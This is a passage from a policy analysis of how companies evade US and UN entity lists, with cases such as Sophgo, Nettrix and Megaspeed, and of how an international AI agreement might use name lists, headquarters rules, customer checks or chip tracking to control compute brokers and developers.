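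Huawei had been on the US Entity List since May 2019, and a tighter rule had stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for it after September 2020. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip that TSMC had made. The chip reportedly matched one ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC told the American authorities and stopped supplying Sophgo, which said it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. The US Commerce Department added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

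The chip is good evidence that TSMC's products reached Huawei after 2020, but much weaker evidence of how they got there or whether Sophgo knew. As with the machine tools of the North Korean firm Ryonha, investigators could examine the product itself regardless of any new company name.

| Listed party | Listed | Other company | Time to reappear | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugon | June 2019 | Nettrix, founded by former executives | About 6 months | More than 5 years |
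| Inspur Group | March 2023 | Inspur Electronic Information, an existing affiliate | None | 2 years |
| Huawei | May 2019 | Sophgo, which denied any dealings with Huawei | Unknown | Unknown; 3 months after the chip's discovery |

These corrections took at least as long as the UN's, although Commerce did not need China's or Russia's consent. The sample is tiny, and Commerce may have had no grounds to list Nettrix on the day it was founded. Still, the need for consensus can't be the only reason that lists go out of date.

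These gaps mattered less for the most advanced AI chips, because since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send them to anyone in China. Nettrix and Inspur's affiliate could not freely buy those chips whether or not Commerce had listed the companies. The later listings mainly extended the restriction to less advanced American goods.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a compute broker in Singapore, buys AI chips through its affiliates and rents out computing capacity. Bloomberg, cited by Liang, found that the affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, and called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. American officials suspect that some of the chips went to China. The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six others to the Entity List on 23 November 2026.

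Megaspeed registered in Singapore in September 2015 as 7Road International, a spin-off of a Chinese gaming business, and took its new name in March 2023. The change came more than three and a half years before the listing, and before the American investigation opened, so it can't have been a way around either. Commerce recorded the old name as an alias from the first day, which makes the entry better in this respect than many on the UN's lists.

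Commerce also tried to list the whole corporate family at once. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the seven entries include Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, and its affiliates in Malaysia and Thailand. Another is Apex Enterprise Solutions, which belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, one of the Malaysian companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed, the chip firm*, says the other six companies are seen as Megaspeed affiliates, but a company that helps finance another is not necessarily part of it. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to defend itself.

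#### What the evidence supports

Commerce based the listings on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. It did not find that anyone had diverted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. As of late November 2026, there were no reports of criminal charges against it.

Three different things might have happened, and they were not equally illegal:

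- If Megaspeed or its customers physically sent restricted chips to China without a licence, that broke American export law.
- If Megaspeed's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, exporters needed a licence to send it such chips even in Malaysia. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), a legal analysis, explains that this requirement was already in force worldwide before January 2025.
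- If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Chinese companies used them over the internet, the rental was generally legal until November 2026.

Public evidence doesn't show which of these applies. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the US government has spent more than a year investigating both the possible smuggling and who owns Megaspeed. Megaspeed's sole director, Tan Yong Pong, is also the sole director of Swiftdata, and his whereabouts were unclear in November 2026. The Straits Times visited Swiftdata's newly registered address that month and found an interior design firm there.

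#### Why the listing took so long

Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, according to its joint statement with the US Department of Justice (2026). The listing came 23 to 34 months later, depending on the month the investigation began. In June 2025, Commerce's agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its own "no sell" list that same month, 17 months before the government listed it. Bloomberg's import figure runs to November 2025, but it doesn't show whether any hardware arrived after Nvidia's decision.

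Part of the delay may have an innocent explanation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce had paused its own inquiry at the prosecutors' request. Prosecutors often want other agencies to stay away from a suspect while they collect evidence, and Megaspeed would probably have noticed a public listing.

Politics probably explains more of the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted the listing for months but that "commerce has the pen". Under the committee's voting rule they could in principle have outvoted Commerce, though Commerce chairs the committee and publishes its decisions. President Trump defended the commerce secretary, saying he was being careful not to upset China. The Megaspeed entries were also the first additions to the Entity List since October 2025, according to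 Reuters, cited in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). A criminal inquiry into one company can't explain why Commerce listed nobody else for over a year.

A scandal finally prompted Commerce to act, much as North Korean missile tests had prompted the Security Council. Less than two weeks before the listing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over affairs, including one with a former Megaspeed executive. (Nvidia's board reinstated him on the day of the listing.) Members of Congress asked why Commerce had done so little about Megaspeed, and Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a law that would have given the department 30 days to decide.

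#### What the listing changes

Megaspeed keeps the hardware it bought before the listing. It may have trouble getting spare parts and updates, which Stanciuc notes is common for listed firms, but the chips will run for years. A UN asset freeze would have gone further by requiring Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to freeze the servers as well as the bank accounts, and customers could not have paid rent for the servers.

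Even the ban on new chips was briefly in dispute. Commerce left out a footnote it often adds to such entries to show that they cover foreign-made products containing American technology. Because Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the entries gave Commerce enough authority to stop them. Commerce replied that a separate rule on advanced computing already covered AI chips made anywhere. Commerce is probably right. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes that the separate rule still applies to every destination. The footnote would matter more for other foreign-made goods.

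It is too early to measure how long Megaspeed takes to reappear. Nvidia's sales ban was already widely known inside Megaspeed in 2025, so the company had plenty of time to prepare, and a new buyer with the same customers might well predate the listing.

### Chips that reach China without a listed buyer

Prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases in which it seems not to have mattered whether the buyer was on a list. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. They allegedly conspired to sell billions of dollars' worth of servers with restricted AI chips to buyers in China, though no court had yet tested the accusations. Police arrested Liaw and Sun, while Chang remained a fugitive.

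According to the prosecutors, the three used false documents and a pass-through company that concealed the real customers, and set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors. The pass-through company served the same purpose as a North Korean front, but the alleged offence was sending the servers to China without a licence, whoever the buyer was. Prosecutors therefore have to trace the servers, but don't have to show that the company acted for somebody on a list.

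The allegation about dummy servers is the more worrying one for anyone who hopes to replace name checks with inspections. An inspector counting machines in a warehouse may be counting dummies, just as a port official may read a false number painted on a ship.

By November 2026, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants over alleged semiconductor smuggling in six investigations under the Trump administration. Listing a buyer under its accurate name does not always stop it from getting the goods. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reported purchases by universities, which can hardly close and reopen under another name. An American exporter can refuse to sell to them, but it has little control over resellers inside China.

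### Six weeks of the Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025 an exporter could usually sell to a listed company's subsidiary if the subsidiary was legally separate and would not pass the goods on. Commerce advised caution but required no licence. The Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together held a stake of 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly. The Treasury also adds stakes together in this way. An exporter that knew of a listed shareholder but not the size of its stake had to find out the size or apply for a licence.

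The rule would have made the Megaspeed listing much simpler. Swiftdata owns all of Megaspeed, so one entry for Swiftdata would have covered Megaspeed and any subsidiary in which Megaspeed held at least half. Apex would still have needed its own entry, because Alibaba owns it.

A 50 percent ownership rule would not have covered Inspur Group's server-making affiliate, because Inspur Group controlled it with only about a third of the shares. The rule would have covered Nettrix only if Sugon or other listed parties had owned at least half of the company.

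The rule applied for about six weeks. After trade talks between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, and China suspended new controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the US suspension until 10 January 2027. The notice contains no explanation for the extra two months.

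The suspension has given listed companies advance public notice of the rule. If the rule returns in January, they will have had more than 15 months to reduce their stakes in subsidiaries below 50 per cent or sell the subsidiaries to friendly owners. At least some have probably done so, although a company that expects governments to bargain the rule away again may not have bothered.

### A rule about headquarters

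For AI chips, the United States already had a broader rule than either the Entity List or the Affiliates Rule. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. China, including Hong Kong, is the most important of these. This is a **status rule**, which covers every company with a certain property, named or not.

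The rule stopped Chinese companies from buying the chips, but not from using them over the internet in somebody else's data centre. Commerce had advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud did not count as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The advice had little to do with training AI at the time, but by 2026 renting chips was a practical substitute for owning them, so a company barred from buying them could still get most of their use.

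The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closed this gap from 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to a company covered by the headquarters test. This applies wherever the data centre is and whatever the customer is called.

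#### How much computing counts

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". To find a chip's figure, one multiplies the number of trillion operations it can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equal to

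12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

The threshold is roughly 330 chips for the newer B200, which has a figure of about 36,000. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, so the threshold covers far more than the largest projects, though it still excludes small customers.

Operators can't avoid the threshold just by spreading work across several of their own buildings, because the rule adds together data centres that share resources and work as one network. Morrison Foerster advises operators to examine whether Commerce might treat their sites as linked, and suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule adds sites together. Commerce is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

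The rule also requires a licence when a data centre that bought chips for permitted customers later starts providing large amounts of computing to a Chinese one. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster calls some of Commerce's claims about the legality of such earlier arrangements "contestable", so courts may still have to decide which rentals before November 2026 were lawful.

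Commerce added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Exporters now need a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. The requirement applies even if the recipient is a new company that is on no list.

#### What it fixes

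In this invented example, the United States has put Larkfield, an AI developer in Shenzhen, on the Entity List. The table shows how Larkfield and five other companies would fare under the different tests, assuming the Affiliates Rule is in force.

| Company | Entity List by name | With the Affiliates Rule | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield under a new name | Covered, but a name search misses it | Same | Covered |
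| Its wholly owned subsidiary in Malaysia | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A Shenzhen firm that former staff own and run | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A Singapore firm that Larkfield secretly owns | Not covered | Covered in law, but hard to detect | Covered in law, but hard to detect |
| A Singapore firm that former staff really do own and run | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
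| An unrelated weather forecaster in Shenzhen | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The headquarters test covers renamed companies and most successors without anyone having to update a list. Sugon and Nettrix are both in China, so the test would treat them the same from the day Nettrix opened. This is an improvement on listing companies by name, since Commerce took more than five years to add Nettrix.

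That improvement makes things harder for the weather forecaster, which needs a licensed supplier to rent a large number of advanced chips abroad, even though nobody suspects it of anything. Commerce reviews licence applications case by case, and it exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or posts to show to users of online shops and social media. The exemption spares some ordinary businesses, but a data centre operator may now have to find out what a customer's computing is for, as well as where its parent company is.

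#### Hidden owners

The test still depends on someone knowing who the ultimate parent is, and a customer's registration in Singapore proves very little about that. Commerce requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control. In export law, "knowledge" also includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by refusing to look. But a seller that looks carefully and finds a convincing false owner may have no reason to stop the sale.

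Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to identify a company's ultimate owner. Its immediate owner is on the public register, and American investigators have had years, access to Nvidia's sales records and an interview with its chief executive. Yet the government has not said publicly who ultimately owns the company, though it may know and be withholding the answer to protect the criminal case. A data centre operator with a few weeks to sign a contract will usually know much less about who owns a new customer.

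Using a false owner is still more trouble than changing a company's name. The real owner has to trust somebody with shares in a business that may hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and has to send money and instructions without leaving records of control. Asking who paid for the chips and who is using them is much more useful to a seller than searching for "7Road International", although it takes longer and the customer may lie.

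A company can also move its headquarters. If a Chinese developer's managers and owners really relocate to Singapore, the test may stop applying even though there is no fraud. The company should still be covered if only its registered office moves, but a seller may struggle to tell the two cases apart. Commerce will have to decide how much of a company must leave China before it no longer counts as headquartered there.

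Commerce can put pressure on the places where such companies register. It warned in the remote access rule that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. Singapore is also investigating Megaspeed, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said after the listing that he did not want companies to use the country to get around American export controls. Singapore's cooperation helps because it can question directors and search offices there, which an American exporter can't do.

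Congress may soon change the rules again. In late November 2026, several export-control bills, including the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, were on course to be included in the annual defence legislation.

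## What follows for an international agreement that would name AI developers or compute brokers?

No publicly known AI agreement in force lists companies by name, and the main draft treaties would limit computing power instead. If a future agreement did name companies, a listing would probably hold back an AI developer for longer than a compute broker, because a developer needs large data centres and a skilled team, while a broker can start again with a new company and a willing supplier. Tracking the chips would make the broker's name matter less, but governments would first have to know where the chips are.

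### What the drafts would restrict

The Council of Europe's AI treaty, the first binding one, relies on the signatories' own laws and the European Court of Human Rights for enforcement, according to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*. It has no list of named entities like the 1718 Committee's. Governments have struggled even to agree on whether a treaty should cover private companies, judging by Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*.

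Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans, have drafted a far stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training an AI model with more than 10^24 total arithmetic operations (FLOP), and would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Outside monitored sites, no one could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025.

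*Article II* of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book about AI risk, gives an H100's speed as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Sixteen H100s running at half that speed would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The limit applies whoever owns the chips, so changing a company's name doesn't affect it.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also bans AI development above a set amount of computing. *Article VI* of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website also restricts sales by the buyer's treaty status. Members could sell AI chips to one another but not to countries outside the treaty or to "other entities".

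These drafts list no names, so they deal mainly with updating numbers and technical definitions. Scher and colleagues would let governments change the FLOP thresholds after the agreement takes effect. The council in charge would start with only the United States and China, partly so that few governments have to agree to a change. Two governments should find it easier to agree than the 15 members of a UN sanctions committee, but these two have been on opposite sides of the dispute over the Iran list.

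The thresholds can go out of date too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP to train could be matched with 10^22 after a little over four years, and a developer could train it without asking for permission. This is one reason the draft would also restrict research on better training methods.

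### What has to stay the same?

To judge how much a listing would hurt a company, it helps to ask what must stay the same for its work to continue.

| | Frontier AI developer | Compute broker |
|---|---|---|
| People | A large team of specialists | A few people whom suppliers and customers trust |
| Equipment | Tens of thousands of chips and a very large power supply | None if it only resells chips; servers if it rents them out |
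| Money | Investors willing to fund years of work | A bank account, and credit or advance payments |
| Customers | Often millions, who look for it by name | Possibly only a few, who can learn a new name privately |
| Contracts | Long agreements for chips, buildings and electricity | Purchase and rental contracts that another company can sign |
| Brand | Very valuable | Worth little |

A developer could change its name in a day, but the change would be easy to notice because it would still have the same buildings, electricity contracts and staff. Such a developer resembles the Iranian missile makers, which mostly kept their names and ordered parts through front companies. A listed developer might also keep its name and get its chips or computing time through brokers, so listing developers would probably bring brokers more business.

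A compute broker is much more like a North Korean trading shell than an AI developer is. Leader (Hong Kong) International, for example, arranged shipments for the arms dealer KOMID, which soon signed missile contracts through another company. Such a firm has little that its customers cannot get from another firm.

Between 2023 and 2024, the assets of Megaspeed, the broker that the United States listed in November 2026, rose from $33 million to $3 billion and its revenue from nothing to $294 million, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its filings list only two officers, a director and a company secretary, though it may have had many other employees. A replacement company could presumably grow as quickly if it found a supplier and the money.

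The supplier's trust is harder to replace. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the month after American investigators asked for its sales records, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). But a broker does not always need Nvidia's approval. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a supply chain with a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world. Under American law, Nvidia is generally not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless it knows that the reseller plans to divert them.

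A broker that owns the servers it rents out is less like a shell company and more like Ocean Maritime Management, whose ships passed to new companies on paper but remained the same ships. Investigators could track the servers as they would the ships if they had reliable serial numbers.

### A broker that comes back in two months

Suppose an international committee lists an invented broker, Tessel Compute. Tessel stops trading and spends two months and $2 million setting up a new company. The new company makes $1.5 million a month until the committee adds its name to the list, and Tessel then sets up another. The table shows the three years after the first listing. The middle column uses the seven months it took to list Ryonha's alias Millim, the shortest correction time among the North Korean cases.

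| | Corrected after 1 month | After 7 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New companies | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Months of trading | 12 | 28 | 34 |
| Profit before set-up costs | $18 million | $42 million | $51 million |
| Set-up costs | $24 million | $8 million | $2 million |
| Result | $6 million loss | $34 million profit | $49 million profit |

In the long run, Tessel's entry is up to date 67 per cent of the time if corrections take one month and 5 per cent if they take three years, matching the earlier formula for current entries. Tessel cares more about the money. A new company pays for itself after $2 million / $1.5 million a month = 1.33 months, or about 40 days. If the committee always acts sooner than that, Tessel has no commercial reason to come back.

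Tessel could avoid the two-month gap by preparing companies in advance, but this would not change the 40 days. If corrections took one month, it would trade without interruption but use up 36 companies and lose $18 million. A committee that wants to put a broker out of business should therefore worry more about how quickly it makes corrections than about how quickly the broker sets up new companies.

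A customer could undo this result by paying Tessel an extra $500,000 for each month of trading, which would be enough to cover the $6 million loss. A government or a listed developer that badly needed chips might well pay that. And if Tessel sells chips instead of renting them out, its customers keep everything it delivered before each correction.

### Developers that are harder to pin down

#### The team moves to a new firm

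The advantage of naming a developer shrinks if its staff leave for a new company and take the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. The new company could have the old one's product within days, whereas Nettrix had to build its own servers after its founders left Sugon.

A new firm set up to replace a listed AI developer would still need chips. It would need far fewer to run the existing model than to train the next one, so the listing would delay future models more than current sales. A developer that rents all its computing is more like a broker, because it has fewer assets to leave behind than one that owns its data centres.

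Under UN-style rules, a listed company's model weights might count as its property, which would make it illegal to hand them over to a new firm. But copying the weights leaves the original file in place, so investigators might not notice the transfer. If the new firm were an independent successor, the committee would probably need to list it separately.

#### A government shelters the developer

An AI developer protected by its government may not need to change its name. Ryonha, for example, kept exhibiting machine tools in Pyongyang under its own name after it was listed. A protected AI developer could keep its staff, electricity and domestic customers, and the listing would mainly cut it off from foreign chips, money and sales.

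Getting a leading AI developer listed would probably be difficult in the first place. Most frontier AI development happens in the United States and China, as Scher and colleagues note, and it is hard to imagine either country allowing the UN to list its leading developer. A committee modelled on the UN's could more easily list brokers in smaller countries, but those brokers are also the companies most able to return under another name.

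Scher and colleagues propose pressuring a country that shelters a dangerous project, first with export controls and economic sanctions, then with stronger measures if those fail. This may work against a small country that imports its chips. If the United States or China sheltered the developer, the agreement itself would be close to collapse.

#### Anyone can download the model

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. People who have copies can keep running it even if the developer no longer exists. Listing the developer might prevent its next release, but no single company's closure would stop people from using a model it has already released.

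Limits on training have the same weakness. Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to stop anyone from training dangerous models, because controlling the models' use afterwards would take more invasive measures. If a published model runs on a handful of chips, even the ban on unmonitored clusters may not apply to its users.

### Four ways to write the rule

The delays in this table are estimates. The UN and US cases support the first two fairly well, but there is much less experience of tracking AI chips.

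| Design | Likely delay | Wrongful catches | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names alone | Seven months to several years for a new name | Few, mostly companies with similar names | A name and grounds for listing it |
| Names with registration numbers and key people | Almost none for a renamed company; months or years for a new one with unfamiliar people | Some former colleagues and professional directors | Company registers and identity documents |
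| Status rule | None if the company's home country is clear; indefinite if its owner is well hidden | Many harmless companies from the countries covered | The ultimate parent company |
| Customer checks and tracked chips | Days to a few months for registered chips | New or unusual customers, and honest firms with poor records | Owners, usage records and the location of each chip |

#### Adding numbers and people to the names

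If a broker's managers set up another company, it would have a different registration number, so the list would have to include the managers too.

A company's filings may not name the people who control it. Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, ended her term as managing director in late 2023, according to media reports cited by AsiaOne. Yet she was chief executive when American agents interviewed her in June 2025, and the Singaporean government later described her as one of the company's key controllers. The Straits Times reported that police warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, but found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations. A check of registered directors in 2024 could easily have missed her.

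Listing the few people who control a broker is reasonable, but listing a developer's researchers would be much harder to justify. Scher and colleagues think that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict. Most of those who change jobs will do so for ordinary reasons, and a list that treated every job change as evasion would punish people for their profession.

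#### Covering everyone with the same status

An agreement could cover every company from certain countries, as the American rule does, or allow sales only to members, as the draft treaty does. Changing its name would then not help a broker unless it also hid where its owners were.

Sellers still have to understand the rule. The United States first required licences for advanced computing items going to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China on 17 November 2023. Two and a half years later, the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS) had to clarify in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement applied to such companies wherever they were.

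A government can also abandon a broad rule. The United States published a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, announced that May that it would not enforce it, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. It may continue to use the suspended Affiliates Rule as leverage in trade talks with China, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. An international agreement might be more stable, because one government could not legally trade the rule away without the others, but this would also make it harder to fix a rule that covered too many companies.

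#### Making suppliers check their customers

Cloud providers could take over some of the checking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments or an international regulator require large providers to verify every customer above a certain level of use. Only approved customers could get enough computing power to train frontier models.

A list of banned companies lets a newcomer buy until somebody identifies it. If the agreement lists approved companies instead, a newcomer cannot buy until somebody checks it, so a broker that abandons its old name also loses its approval. Honest new companies then have to wait if the committee is slow.

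The United States already requires some of this. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) makes certain exports of advanced chips depend on the recipient screening its own customers for unauthorised remote access. The applicant must also list any remote users who are from, or have a parent company in, one of eight places, including China and Russia.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a customer refused by one provider can try to get around the checks by dividing its work among several others or going to another country. It describes a proposal for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data. But each provider sees only the chip-hours used on its own service. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that cloud companies share information about suspicious customers, as banks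 do to detect fraud.

Avellar and Grunewald rate thorough customer checks as moderately effective. The checks can uncover hidden owners before a sale, but they depend on company data that may be incomplete, and they cannot show what happens to the chips afterwards.

#### Following the chips

Several proposals would track the hardware from the factory onwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends registering the main chip factories and monitoring what they produce. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes licences that identify each chip, its recipient and any planned transfer, along with cameras in data centres and supervised disposal of old chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites a recommendation that chip makers and sellers report every transfer.

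Timing an AI chip's reply to a trusted server can help to prove where the chip is. Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that makes their replies hard to fake. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres from the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least about 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore over fibre.

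Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a server network for this method would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is tiny compared with the value of the chips. They note that somebody could manipulate the timing or take over a server, and that the method does not work until the chips are installed and connected. Chips that go missing from a warehouse would therefore never respond to the servers.

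They also suggest picking serial numbers at random and asking the owner to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. An international agreement would presumably use its own inspectors. Suppose a data centre bought 1,000 chips and secretly sold 100. If inspectors request 22 at random, the chance that at least one is missing is about 1 − 0.9^22, or 90 per cent. If only ten chips are gone, they need to request about 205 for the same chance. Random requests are therefore a good way to find a broker that diverts much of its stock, but a poor way to find one that occasionally sells a few chips.

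Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as highly effective, but this is their own judgement, and nobody has tested either method at scale. Serial-number labels alone are not enough. In the American server-smuggling case, the alleged dummy machines had copied labels, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A key inside a working chip should be much harder to copy than a label or a number painted on a ship.

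Tracking also misses chips that were never on the register. Avellar and Grunewald point out that international nuclear inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s partly because they concentrated on declared sites. An agreement would need intelligence and other sources to find undeclared data centres, and it would also need to find chips that companies bought before tracking began.

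### Differences from the North Korean and Iranian cases

AI chips should be easier to control than most of the goods that North Korea and Iran bought. Thousands of firms can supply valves, but very few can design or make advanced AI chips. If those few refuse to supply a broker, the broker has to find a reseller or buy used chips. This is the best reason to expect more from an AI agreement than the UN lists achieved, as long as advanced chips come from only a few companies.

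Technical change makes slow corrections to a listing more harmful. AI chips are useful for only a few years, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, so a correction that takes three years could last for most of the useful life of everything a broker buys. A broker also has to keep replacing its chips, which gives suppliers repeated chances to refuse it, whereas a missile factory may need a particular machine only once.

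The legitimate trade in computing power is also much larger than North Korea's legitimate trade. Investigators could treat almost any North Korean trading company abroad with suspicion, but thousands of ordinary businesses rent computing power. Megaspeed described itself on its website as one of Nvidia's official cloud partners. Fast growth and large chip orders are normal in this industry, so they do little to distinguish a front company from a successful start-up.

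### Notice and appeal

A listing can ruin an honest company, and an AI developer may have thousands of employees and millions of users who depend on it. The company should be able to see the case against it and respond. The UN is a poor model for this. People and companies on its al-Qaeda and Islamic State list can ask an independent ombudsperson to review their case, but those on the North Korea list can only ask the committee's members to remove them.

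The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website does not obviously give companies a better way to appeal. Article IV allows members to appeal to the treaty's director or executive council if officials take too long over a training run. The members are governments, so a company would need its own government to appeal on its behalf.

The risks of giving advance notice differ between developers and brokers. With a month's notice, a developer could not move a data centre, though it could copy its model weights in an afternoon. A broker could sell its chips and empty its bank account in that time. To limit these risks, an agreement could stop new chip deliveries at once and require a hearing before anything more severe.

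Tessel shows that a committee would have little time to act, since a new company recovers its cost in 40 days. A committee could list a suspected replacement provisionally and decide within 60 days whether to keep the listing. The agreement would have to settle what happens if the members cannot agree by the deadline. If the listing lapses, one friendly government can free a broker by refusing to confirm it, but if the listing stays in force, an innocent company can be kept off the market indefinitely by one hostile government.
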